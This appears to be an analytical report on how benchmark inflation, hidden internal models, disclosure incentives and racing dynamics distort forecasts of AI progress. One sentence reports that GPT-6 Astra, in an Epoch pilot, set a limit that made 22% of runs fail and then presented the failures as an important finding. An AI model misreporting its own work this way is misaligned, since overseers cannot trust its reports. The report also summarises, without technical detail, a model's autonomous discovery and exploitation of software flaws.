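A forecaster can use scores from either a developer's own harness or the standard one, as long as the whole series uses the same harness. Many news outlets compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the higher figure came from OpenAI's harness and the lower one from the standard harness. TNW had made the same mistake in its earlier coverage. With the standard harness for both models, the score rose by 55 points from Sol to Astra, instead of 92.

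### What inflated scores do to a forecast

Suppose AI's ability, measured on a scale such as time horizon, doubles every six months. If developers always overstate it by 25%, the trend line is too high but has the right slope. An overstatement of 25% equals log₂ 1.25, or about 0.32 doublings, so every forecast date is about two months too early. If ability doubled every two years, the same overstatement would make the dates almost eight months too early.

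Forecasts are further off if the exaggeration keeps growing. Suppose real ability doubles every six months, which is a fourfold rise each year. If the overstatement also grows by 25% a year, reported ability rises fivefold. A forecaster who knows the current level correctly but extends the reported trend for three years will multiply that level by 125 instead of 64, so the forecast will be almost double the true figure. A level that is really three years away will seem to be 31 months away.

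A single inflated score can make growth look faster than it was if it is the latest in the series. If the score from a year ago was accurate and the new one is 25% too high, fourfold growth looks fivefold. Outsiders have also had the least time to check the newest scores.

An inflated score at the start of a series has the opposite effect, because it makes later progress look smaller. If the right FrontierMath score for the end of 2024 was 10%, instead of the 24% that o3's developer announced, then the gain in 2025 was 1.82 in log-odds, not 0.78. Repeating the larger gain in 2026 would have given a forecast of 81% for the end of that year, while repeating the smaller one would have given 60%. Both forecasts are below the 94% that AI had reached by September, but the one based on the announced score is much further off.

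An error of two to five months matters little in an AGI forecast with a ten-year range, but it matters more when predicting next year's benchmark scores or judging which company is ahead. According to Epoch AI, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so one point equals less than a month of progress. The 90% confidence interval for o3 on this index runs from 145.3 to 148.5, which is nearly three months of progress. Even when scores are not exaggerated, a forecaster cannot place a model on the trend line much more precisely than that.

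### Benchmark scores and real work

An accurate score can also be a poor measure of how useful a model is. To measure usefulness, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results as it would grade its employees' work. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to AI. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led in October 2026, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average. In one pilot experiment, Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

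An AI that scores 65% may have met only the easy requirements, so it isn't necessarily 65% of the way to doing the job. Hong and colleagues say Epoch would have rejected or revised all of these pieces of work if an employee had submitted them.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes the November round of Epoch's tasks, in which GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two roughly tied on the ECI, which is based on benchmarks. None of the six models tested met the standard for an employee on any task, though two of Anthropic's reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better work by people.

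The 17-point gap could partly be chance. If the difference between the two models varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, an average over 11 tasks has a margin of error of about 15 points. On that assumption, Fable is probably better at Epoch's work, but the true difference could be anywhere from 2 to 32 points.

The gap also doesn't prove that OpenAI inflated its scores, because an overall index can hide opposite strengths. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* shows this for the previous pair of models. Astra led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the overall index and set a record of 170 in mathematics, but trailed by 164 to 167 in software engineering. An employer with little need for advanced mathematics might well find the lower-ranked model more useful.

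Other tests of professional work rank the models differently. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and finance, although they too found it weak at software engineering. Anthropic looks well ahead on Epoch's tasks, but someone who saw only the GDPx results would think OpenAI was.

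AI can score low on real work and still be improving quickly. The Remote Labor Index measures how often human judges find an AI's work on a paid freelance project at least as good as a professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best AI met this standard on 2.5% of the projects when the index came out, and that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has since met it on 15.8%. The score rose by 2.0 in log-odds, about as much as the best scores on Cybench and OSWorld rose in 2025. Some of the gain came from the testers' upgrades to the software around the models.

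### What independent testing can correct

An outside tester can run every model under the same conditions and publish all the results, which can change the ranking. OpenAI's charts showed GPT-6 Astra ahead of Fable 5.1 on almost every benchmark, but eWeek reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Fable first on its own index.

Held-out tasks, which the tester keeps private, guard against contamination. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a test based on a research paper that the models had never seen, so they could not have remembered the answer. The paper introduced a new way for an AI to learn from its own mistakes. Epoch gave AI agents thousands of dollars' worth of computing time and asked them to invent a technique that would improve a model as much. The best result was 15% of the human researchers' improvement. However, one paper is a small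 sample of AI research, and many human researchers might also have failed to match its result.

Developers can usually see even private test questions, because most frontier models run only on their developers' computers and testers have to send the questions there. Singh and colleagues note that companies hosting their own models receive every prompt that Arena visitors send to those models. A developer could also train on a tester's questions unless a contract or technical protection prevented it. If it didn't have the answers, it could hire experts to work them out. Sarma and colleagues favour tests that add new questions every month or generate them as the test runs, along with private sets under strict access controls. But if the new questions are harder or easier than the old ones, the difference in difficulty will look like a change in the pace of progress.

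Independent tests can also have faults. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch reviewed eight benchmarks. It classed one as verified and three as flawed, and the other four did not provide enough information to judge. A model's ECI score can also change even if the model stays the same. Lee gives Fable 5.1 a score of 164, but by late October Epoch had it at 166, presumably because new results had come in. Two points is about seven weeks of progress at the recent rate.

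Testers can even make progress look slower than it is. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Removing the task keeps the test focused on work that AI can't yet do, but it also holds down the average score. A forecaster who extrapolated from those averages would therefore underestimate how quickly AI was taking over Epoch's work. It would be better to extrapolate from the number of tasks Epoch has handed over to AI.

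Outside testers also cannot stop a developer from trying many versions privately and submitting only the best. Singh and colleagues recommend limiting each company to perhaps three private versions at a time on the Arena and permanently publishing every version's score. With three equally good versions and noise of 10 points, the best score would still be about 8 points too high on average, but readers could see the other two scores and correct for the error.

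## What companies reveal and what they hide

Even an accurate score describes only a model that its developer has chosen to show, and the company's staff may already be using a better one. Forecasters who rely on public scores therefore see progress late, and the length of the delay depends partly on when companies think disclosing it will benefit them.

### How far ahead the internal models are

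Suppose AI's ability doubles every six months, and each model becomes public 2.5 months after its developer has it working. The developer's best model is then always about a third more capable than the best public one. A forecaster who correctly extends the public trend will predict that developers reach each milestone 2.5 months later than they do. This error would be the same if progress were faster or slower. If developers also overstated the ability of their released models by a third, that alone would make forecasts 2.5 months too early, and the two errors would cancel.

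The lag causes errors only in forecasts of when an AI will first have some ability. For questions that require a publicly accessible system, like the Manifold one, the public trend is the right one to extend, and an employee who went by the internal models would predict too early a date.

The clearest estimate of the lag in 2026 is a personal judgement in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* (Buck and Anders, 2026). Buck, a safety researcher at Redwood Research, guesses that the information he would get from working at a frontier developer would help him about as much as seeing 2.5 months into the future. The company staff he asked gave a similar median answer. The figure covers everything useful to a safety researcher, including training methods and how colleagues react to bad news, so it does not measure how far ahead the models are. Buck also hears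 a lot of industry gossip, so a forecaster who only reads published results is probably further behind.

He thinks insiders now learn little about the models themselves before everyone else does. OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and kept the work behind its o1 reasoning model secret for about ten months. Anthropic published test results for Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, one month after its staff began using it. Buck and Anders attribute the shorter lag mainly to competition, because a company with close rivals can't hold back its best model for long.

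When the lag between developing a model and revealing it shrinks, progress looks faster than it is. The public learned about o1 in September 2024 and Mythos Preview in April 2026, 19 months apart. Inside the companies, the corresponding dates were about November 2023 and March 2026, 28 months apart. Someone who went by the public dates would have seen 28 months of progress in 19 and overestimated the pace by almost half. The true distortion was probably smaller, because these are two hand-picked models from different companies and early work on o1 was not a finished model. Still, some of the apparent acceleration since 2024 could come from companies publishing sooner.

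If companies become more secretive, the distortion reverses. Suppose the lag grows from one month to seven over a year. Outsiders would see only six months of progress in that year and might conclude that AI was slowing down. Buck and Anders think this could happen if automated AI research puts one company clearly ahead, since it would then be under less pressure to release anything. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 researchers who clearly addressed the question expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, while 20% expected a public release. One described a compromise in which a company never releases its largest model but uses it to train cheaper ones for sale. Others thought that commercial pressure, leaks and a culture of boasting would reveal the models' abilities anyway.

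Public records of AI progress can miss models that companies have not released. Epoch AI estimates how far models that anyone can download trail the best closed ones, but it warns in *Open models lag closed models by 4 months* that the true gap is probably larger whenever closed developers have stronger unpublished models. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) adds a safety concern, that outsiders find it especially hard to judge what thieves could do with an unreleased model.

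*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that when a company uses its best unreleased model to speed up its own research, this affects when its next products arrive. Outsiders can't observe this process, so METR needed special access to estimate the speed-up at Anthropic. SB 53, a California law, requires companies to report every three months on the risks of models they use internally, but the reports go to a state emergency office. The paper also finds that the line between exempt "research" and regulated "deployment" is vague enough for some internal systems to escape such rules.

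### Whether an announcement discourages rivals

A company that makes a breakthrough has to guess how its rivals would react to the news. *Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race* (Kocourek, 2021) models two firms that each need two breakthroughs to win a patent. Each firm chooses how hard to work, which sets its chance of a breakthrough at any moment, and its costs rise with the square of that effort.

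In the simplest version, the firms can see each other's progress. The table shows how hard a rival works when the patent is worth 1, effort *e* costs *e*²/2 and the firms discount the future at 10%.

| Rival's own progress | Its effort if the other firm has no breakthrough | Its effort if the other firm has one |
|---|---|---|
| No breakthrough | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| One breakthrough | 0.47 | 0.70 |

When a firm learns of a rival's breakthrough, it slows down if it is behind, because it now has less chance of winning. If it has had its own breakthrough, it speeds up because the two firms are level.

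When progress is secret, a firm has to weigh these reactions without knowing how far its rival has got. Kocourek finds that a firm announces a breakthrough immediately only if breakthroughs are hard, since the rival will then probably stay behind for a long time. If breakthroughs are easy, neither firm ever announces one. If the difficulty is in between, each firm would like the other to announce first, and once one has, the other keeps its own success secret for good.

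Later work also studies the choice to reveal progress. According to *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026), Kocourek and Kováč (2026) work out when revealing progress discourages a rival from continuing. Shao, Wu and Zhang (2026) add that a milestone also encourages the rival by showing that the goal can be reached. In their model, firms announce a milestone when the discouragement outweighs the encouragement.

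An announcement can also give rivals useful knowledge. Gill (2004), in *Strategic Disclosure of Intermediate Research Results*, considers a leader that has finished the first stage of a project before its rival. If competition for customers is weak and development costs are moderate, a leader with poor results gives up and says nothing. One with promising results announces them, hoping the rival will quit. One with very good results usually stays silent, because the details would help the rival too much. Silence can therefore mean either failure or a very good result, and a forecaster who reads it as a lack of progress may miss the most important advances.

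Frontier developers release models within weeks of one another, so these economic models of innovation races would predict a good deal of secrecy. *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races* (Kim and Poggi, 2025) also finds that very large rewards for winning discourage disclosure. But the firms in Kocourek's model compete only for a patent. AI companies need customers, staff and investors long before any race is over, and they can attract all three by announcing progress.

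The best evidence on how rivals react comes from the drug industry, where companies have to run trials in a fixed order. Zhang (2023), in *Corporate R&D Investments Following Competitors' Voluntary Disclosures*, found that companies invested less in a treatment area after a strong rival announced early trials and more after a weak rival did. Kao (2025), in *Information Disclosure and Competitive Dynamics*, found that the approval of a competitor's drug made companies less likely to report their own trial results. AI companies may respond differently, because drug trials take years and regulators check the results.

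### Announcing software before it is ready

Companies sometimes announce products that they cannot yet supply. Bayus, Jain and Rao (2001) studied 123 important software products from 1985 to 1995. Gill reports that 60% of them came out at least six months after their announcement, and 22% at least a year after. 47% were more than three months late. Measuring the time between announcement and launch leaves out products that never launched, which would include those furthest from ready when they were announced.

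A long wait doesn't prove that a company meant to deceive anyone, since software projects often run late. But competitors accused Microsoft of announcing programs it had not yet developed in order to keep others out of the market. Bayus and his colleagues explain how this could deter even a sceptical rival. If missing an announced date hurts a company, perhaps because a regulator might punish it, only a company with low development costs can risk naming an early one. The rival may believe the date is false and still conclude that it faces a strong competitor. *Vaporware, Suddenware, and Trueware* describes a later model in which an established firm may falsely announce a product to discourage others from developing it.

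A forecaster who treats a product's announcement as its release will date the product too early by the gap between the two. Forecasts about a company can contain both this error and the one caused by hidden models if, in the same year, the company announces an unfinished product and keeps quiet about a research model that already works.

### Ding's model of safety warnings

A warning that a new AI is dangerous also reveals that AI has progressed. Haotian Ding, an economist at Renmin University in Beijing, published a model of this problem in November 2026. In it, a developer tests its AI and finds verifiable evidence of a dangerous ability. If the developer warns the public, others can prepare, for instance by repairing vulnerable software, but a rival also hears the warning and has to decide whether to bring forward its next big investment.

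The rival learns from the warning that the danger is real, which makes rushing riskier, and that the developer may be advanced, which makes catching up more valuable. The warning contains no test scores or technical details, so the rival has to infer the developer's progress from the decision to issue a warning.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| *q* | Share of developers with such evidence that are advanced | 0.6 |
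| *u* | How likely the rival must think it is that the developer is advanced before speeding up pays | 0.5 |
| *K*_H | An advanced developer's loss if the rival speeds up | 4 |
| *K*_L | A less advanced developer's loss if the rival speeds up | 2 |
| *C* | Highest possible cost of preparing a warning; costs are spread evenly from 0 to *C* | 10 |
| *b* | The developer's benefit from warning | 4 or 5 |
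| *x* | Chance that the rival speeds up after a warning | Found by solving the model |

A developer warns if the benefit exceeds its cost of preparing the warning plus its expected loss from the rival's reaction. Because preparation costs are spread evenly, an advanced developer warns with probability (*b* − 4*x*)/10 and a less advanced one with probability (*b* − 2*x*)/10.

When *b* = 4, both kinds of developer would warn 40% of the time if the rival never sped up. The rival would then think that 60% of warnings came from advanced developers, which is above its threshold of 50%, so it would want to speed up. If it always sped up, advanced developers would never warn and less advanced ones would warn 20% of the time. Every warning would then come from a less advanced developer, so the rival would not want to speed up.

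The only stable outcome is in between, where the rival is exactly indifferent. Warnings must then come equally often from the two kinds of developer:

0.6 × (*b* − 4*x*) = 0.4 × (*b* − 2*x*)

This gives *x* = *b*/8, so at *b* = 4 the rival speeds up after half of all warnings. Suppose a government subsidy or better publicity raises the benefit of warning to 5.

| | *b* = 4 | *b* = 5 |
|---|---|---|
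| Advanced developers that warn | 20% | 25% |
| Less advanced developers that warn | 30% | 37.5% |
| Warnings after which the rival speeds up | 50% | 62.5% |
| Rival's belief that the developer is advanced | 50% | 50% |
| Dangerous findings that lead the rival to speed up | 12% | 18.75% |

The larger benefit produces more warnings, but it also makes the rival react to a larger share of them. A 25% larger benefit leads to 56% more cases in which the rival speeds up. Someone who checked only whether the warnings were true and how advanced the companies behind them were would see no change.

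The rival's belief stays at 50% because two effects offset each other. If the rival kept reacting to half of all warnings, the larger benefit would raise the share of advanced developers among those who warn, and the rival's belief would rise to about 53%. It would then always do better by speeding up. The rival therefore reacts more often, until enough advanced developers keep quiet to bring its belief back to 50%.

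The model implies that public warnings make developers look less advanced to forecasters than they are. When *b* is 4, 50% of the developers that warn are advanced, compared with 63% of those that find the danger and stay silent.

Ding also considers a confidential channel through which a developer can inform defenders without its rival knowing. If a confidential report is worth 3.8 to the developer and a public warning is worth 4, advanced developers would warn publicly 26% of the time and confidentially 12% of the time, while less advanced ones would warn publicly 39% of the time. The rival would speed up after only 5% of public warnings, because if it reacted more often, advanced developers would all use the confidential channel. After a public warning, the rival would still believe there was a 50% chance that the developer was advanced.

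These results depend on several assumptions. An advanced developer must lose more than a less advanced one when its rival speeds up, or it would have no extra reason to stay silent. The rival must also have a realistic chance of catching up. If the lead were too big to close, signs of progress would discourage the rival, as in Kocourek and Kováč's model. The belief stays at exactly 50% only because there is a single threshold. With many possible rivals whose costs differ, the belief would rise somewhat as the benefit grew, though the number of warnings and the rivals' reactions would still increase together.

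Nobody has tested the model on data from AI companies, and the numbers above are illustrative. Real warnings also tend to include direct evidence of progress, such as benchmark scores. Ding leaves this evidence out to isolate what a rival can infer from the warning alone. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find that firms can gain by committing in advance to reveal their internal progress.

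The effect of voluntary warnings also depends on why the developer benefits from them. Ding shows that if a developer gains only by reducing the risk of an accident that would hurt it too, voluntary warnings make accidents less likely overall, even though some rivals speed up. This result is less certain if the developer also gains publicity, because it might then issue a warning that provokes its rivals more than it helps defenders.

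### Claude Mythos Preview

Ding's main example is Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Anthropic reported that the model had found thousands of software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and warned that the consequences could be severe if such abilities spread. The research institute CSIS reports in *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* that the model also wrote working attacks on its own, some of which combined several flaws. Anthropic did not release the model to the public. It gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing, with up to $100 million in usage credits, so that they could repair their software first.

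Two weeks later, in a podcast interview, Sam Altman called the way Anthropic had presented the model "fear-based marketing". Altman had an interest in how people saw the announcement, since OpenAI competes with Anthropic and had expanded its own restricted cybersecurity programme on 14 April. That programme had been running since February, and Ding notes that no one can tell from public records whether Anthropic's announcement changed OpenAI's plans. The restriction on Anthropic's model fits either view of the company's motives, because it kept a dangerous tool from attackers but also prevented most outsiders from checking how dangerous the tool was.

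By May the sceptics seemed to have the stronger case. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported outside tests suggesting that OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber was as good as Mythos at finding flaws and writing attacks. Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reported that security specialists had reacted more calmly than governments, which had held urgent meetings with banks.

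In June, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Anthropic had claimed a leap in both finding software flaws and exploiting them, and Epoch AI judged the two skills separately. Finding a flaw might mean spotting a line of code that mishandles memory, while exploiting it means working out an input that uses the mistake to crash the program or take control of it.

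Epoch combined about 15 exploitation benchmarks into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five months. Some of the scores came from the developers' own reports, but the UK's AI Security Institute had also found large gains in its simulated attacks on computer networks.

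The review also explains why careful people had thought the models were equal. Some had tested an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, while Glasswing's members received a much stronger version. Several benchmarks were also near saturation, so they could not show the difference that appeared on newer, harder tests.

The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws reported was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. The May level was 3.6 times the 2025 level, but spending 3.6 times as much on an older model could produce the same rise if each dollar found as many flaws as before. Spending did surge with Glasswing, and no unsaturated benchmark measured flaw-finding on its own.

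Some comparisons suggested a modest gain. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that the model was better than earlier AI tools. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated it as highly as elite human researchers, but the model found no new kinds of flaw. Epoch AI concluded that its practical advantage in finding flaws was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious. Those improvements could still save defenders a lot of work.

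Anthropic was therefore right that one of the two skills had improved sharply, but there was not enough public evidence to tell whether it was right about the other. Altman's phrase is hard to assess in the same way because it concerns a motive, and a company can use a real danger as advertising.

Secrecy explains little of the surprise, because the public learned what the model could do only about a month after Anthropic's staff started using it, and the model was seven months ahead of trend. Outsiders' larger mistake was underestimating the rate of progress. According to the technology news site The Decoder, the Institute estimated in November 2025 that hacking ability was doubling every eight months (a 2.8-fold gain in a year), and by February 2026 it had shortened that to 4.7 months (a 5.9-fold gain). Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both went well beyond even the faster trend, though the Institute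 could not tell whether they marked a new trend or a single jump.

### A rumour about the Navier–Stokes problem

In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), OpenAI says that five months later, on 1 September, it heard a rumour that two Millennium Prize Problems had been solved. Nobody had announced a solution, but the company set an unreleased model to work on all the open problems the same day. It had been training that model for only four days and had already seen a jump in the model's mathematical ability.

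The rumour was wrong. It came from work by Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University. On 15 August they had used AI to solve a version of the problem for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction. This was a major result, but the Euler version is not a Millennium problem. They had not published it because the AI's explanation was barely readable, and they were working through the proof step by step so that other mathematicians could follow it.

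Nearly 100 OpenAI agents then solved a different version of the Euler problem in about 50 hours. The company took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes was within reach and moved agents over from the other problems. The successful group, with about 10,000 agents running at once, found the proof on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started. Another 17 hours of work produced a version checked by the proof software Lean. OpenAI learned that the pair had not solved Navier–Stokes only after this, when it contacted them to offer a joint announcement.

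Accounts differ on how much the rumour mattered. OpenAI says it started work on the problem because of both the rumour and its new model's performance. According to Buckmaster, as reported by Scientific American, OpenAI apparently already had a team on the problem, in which case the rumour may only have persuaded the company to commit more computing power. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI denied that the pair's prompts or proofs had influenced its work. The company also said it could not entirely rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped improve its models.

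The programmer Simon Willison thinks OpenAI heard that AI had solved such problems and saw a chance to show off its latest model. He compares this with computer security, where a rumour that a program has a flaw can be enough for someone to find it. Even without technical details, a rumour of success suggests that the search is worth paying for. OpenAI had also just made a breakthrough of its own, and Kocourek's model predicts that rivals in that position will speed up.

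OpenAI announced the proof on 8 September, three days after its agents found it, so outsiders learned about the new ability almost at once. But they could not test the internal model, which OpenAI described as "significantly more capable" than GPT-6 Astra, the best model it had released. OpenAI already had the stronger model when it launched Astra on 3 September, so even outside tests begun that day did not measure the best it had.

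## How forecasts and the race affect each other

The rumour that OpenAI heard on 1 September was false, but within five days the company had solved one of the problems the rumour was about. If the rumour persuaded OpenAI to commit more computing power, it helped to make itself partly true. Forecasts of AI progress can have the same effect, because investors, companies and governments act on them, and those actions change how fast AI improves.

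### Forecasts that help themselves come true

Suppose a respected company head predicts AGI within five years. Investors who believe the prediction put up more money, and the company buys more chips and hires more researchers. Its rivals fear falling behind, so they spend more too. The extra spending makes AGI arrive sooner than it otherwise would, and the forecast ends up closer to the truth. Sarma and colleagues call this effect reflexivity. It can also slow progress, since a pessimistic forecast may discourage investment.

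A forecast can speed up AI development and still be too early. Let *F* be the number of years until AGI in the most influential forecast, and *T* the number of years it takes. If *T* = 6 + 0.4*F*, a forecast of ten years is exactly right. With a forecast of five years, AGI arrives in eight years, which is two years sooner than with the ten-year forecast but three years later than predicted.

The best-known forecast to become an industry's target is Moore's law. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip maker Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year and expected this to continue for a decade. In 1975 he changed the rate to every two years. The American semiconductor industry later used the law as the baseline for its official technology roadmaps, which helped companies, investors and governments plan research together. A shared schedule helps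 because a new generation of chips needs new machines, materials and design software at the same time, and no supplier wants to be ready years before the others.

Fear of competitors also kept companies on schedule. Sarma and colleagues quote Moore's remark from 1996 that such a trend becomes "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because everyone in the industry knows that a company that fails to keep up with the trend will fall behind its competitors. Nobody can measure the effect of Moore's law directly, because there is no history of computing without it to compare against. The doubling began before anyone treated it as a target, so the forecast did not create the trend, but it may have helped sustain it.

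Forecasts steer money towards AI companies, even though the companies have no common roadmap. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* gives the example of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. His 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* called for a trillion-dollar programme of data centres and power supply so that the United States would build advanced AI before China. He then started a hedge fund, which by spring 2026 managed over $1.5 billion and invested mainly in energy, chips and data centres. That is small compared with the hundreds of billions of dollars that American companies are spending, so if the essay had a larger effect, it was on what other people believed.

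### Forecasts that prevent themselves

A forecast can also provoke a reaction that stops it from coming true. If early forecasts lead governments to restrict AI, the formula might be *T* = 14 − 0.4*F*. A forecast of ten years is again exactly right, but a forecast of five years delays AGI until 12 years from now.

Sometimes no public forecast can be accurate. Suppose a government will restrict AI if forecasters put the chance of a disaster above 50%, and the restrictions would cut that chance from 70% to 10%. Any forecast above 50% would then lead to a true chance of 10%, and any other forecast would leave it at 70%. An accurate forecast would exist if the government's response grew gradually with the stated risk.

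AI leaders have started to call for this kind of caution. In September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed slowing AI development to let safety research and institutions catch up. According to *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon supported the idea, and more than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter urging the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown. Critics replied that government intervention might mainly protect the companies already in the lead. These were only proposals, and AI progress sped up during 2026. Forecasts of powerful AI have so far had a more visible effect on investment than on restraint.

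### Overestimating a rival

Companies and countries can start racing because they overestimate a rival's progress. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, many Americans feared that it was also far ahead in long-range missiles. In a National Intelligence Estimate of August 1958, US intelligence agencies judged that the Soviet Union could have 100 intercontinental missiles in 1960 and 500 by 1961 or 1962. John F. Kennedy made this "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. In September 1961, after the first satellite photographs, a new estimate put the number of Soviet launchers at 10 to 25. The real number was about four, and the United States was ahead.

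The analysts had estimated what Soviet factories could produce rather than what Soviet leaders had ordered. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the mistake by boasting about his missiles, and the US Air Force, which wanted money for its own, gave some of the highest estimates. The United States then built 1,000 Minuteman missiles. By the early 1970s the Soviet Union did have more intercontinental missiles than the United States. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had also given Soviet leaders a reason to build them, so the false forecast was at most one cause of the Soviet buildup.

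Transformer argues that American companies have similarly exaggerated China's pursuit of AGI. In 2017, according to the New Yorker, Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said that OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to compete. One official concluded that this was a sales pitch. China's main AI plan does not mention AGI and focuses on using AI throughout the economy, while its latest five-year plan commits China only to exploring "development paths" for general AI. The published evidence doesn't support Altman's claim, although the heads of several Chinese companies do say they want to build AGI, and public plans would not reveal a secret project.

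Talk of a race can affect a rival's behaviour too. At a conference in Shanghai in 2025, a Chinese participant said it was harder for people in China to argue for safety rules because the new US plan for AI opened by declaring a race for "global dominance". Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, warn that both race talk and an actual race could encourage developers to neglect safety and could increase the risk of conflict. They acknowledge that the talk partly reflects real competition for researchers and real national ambitions, and look for other ways to describe AI development that would encourage cooperation.

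A small example, based on the analysis in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), shows the effect of distrust. Suppose a company gains 4 if it and its rival both take care over safety, 3 if it rushes while the rival takes care, 2 if both rush, and 0 if it takes care while the rival rushes. If it thinks the rival will take care with probability *p*, it can expect to gain 4*p* by taking care and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, by rushing. Taking care is better only if *p* is above two-thirds. Both companies would prefer that both take care, but if talk of a race lowers each one's estimate of *p* from 75% to 60%, both will rush. Each will then see the other rushing and conclude that its suspicion was justified.

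### When knowing more makes a race more dangerous

False beliefs can start a race, but accurate information can also make one less safe. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows this with a model in which each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and *µ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first AI, so cutting safety helps a team win. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. When *µ* is large, capability matters more than taking risks. A team's "enmity" measures how much it minds losing, and at an enmity of 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

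Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1, so losing is worth nothing to either, and both know that one leads by 0.3. The team behind can overtake by setting its safety more than 0.3 below the leader's, and it will do so if that leaves it any chance of success. The leader can prevent this only by cutting its own safety to 0.3, since the other team's safety can't go below 0. The leader then wins, with a 70% chance of disaster. If neither team knew how it compared with the other, cutting safety would be less attractive because it might not change who won.

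The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| What each team knows | Enmity 1, *µ* = 2 | Enmity 0.5, *µ* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 50% |
| Only its own | 33% | 78% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

In this model, the race is always safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. It is usually most dangerous when every team knows everyone's capability, but if enmity is low and taking risks matters a lot, this is safer than each team knowing only its own. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can also make teams trust each other less and so make agreements harder, an effect the model does not include.

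The same reasoning shows why a false belief like the missile gap would be dangerous in AI. With an enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.8 ahead can choose a safety level of 0.8 without falling behind. If it wrongly believes it is only 0.2 ahead, it will choose 0.2, and the chance of a disaster will rise from 20% to 80%.

### Whether a rival will stop

In January 2026 Hassabis said he thought he would support a pause in AI development if every competitor paused too. Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world but doubted that anyone could enforce it. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models this problem with two firms that keep improving their technology until they decide to stop for good. Better technology increases a firm's profit, but also the risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits.

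If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, and each knows the other is rational, the race ends. A firm can stop because it knows its rival will see this and stop too. Both will have stopped by the time the risk of disaster from continuing outweighs the extra profit, for instance when another month would raise profits by 1% but carry more than a 1% chance of disaster.

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm thinks the other might be a kind that never stops. In one case, each rational firm would like to stop at once if the other did. They race until disaster strikes if trust is low, and very probably stop if it is high. At intermediate levels, either outcome can sustain itself, so the result depends on what the firms expect of each other. A widely believed forecast that a rival will never slow down could therefore start a race between two firms that both want to stop.

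Faster news about a rival makes it safer for a firm to stop first, but the firm also loses less by waiting for the rival to stop first. When trust between the firms is at an intermediate level, a moderate improvement in monitoring can make it impossible for them to agree to stop at once, although a larger improvement makes it possible again.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* models firms that can slow down and later speed up. In one numerical example, two equally advanced firms would each earn about 16% more if both advanced only as fast as safety research than if both raced. But a firm with a small lead would lose about 1.5% by slowing down if its rival was certain to keep racing. Each firm's best choice again depends on its forecast of what the other will do. Hidden internal AI models make cooperation harder, because a firm that breaks an agreement can build a bigger lead before its rival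 notices.

### An experiment with 338 players

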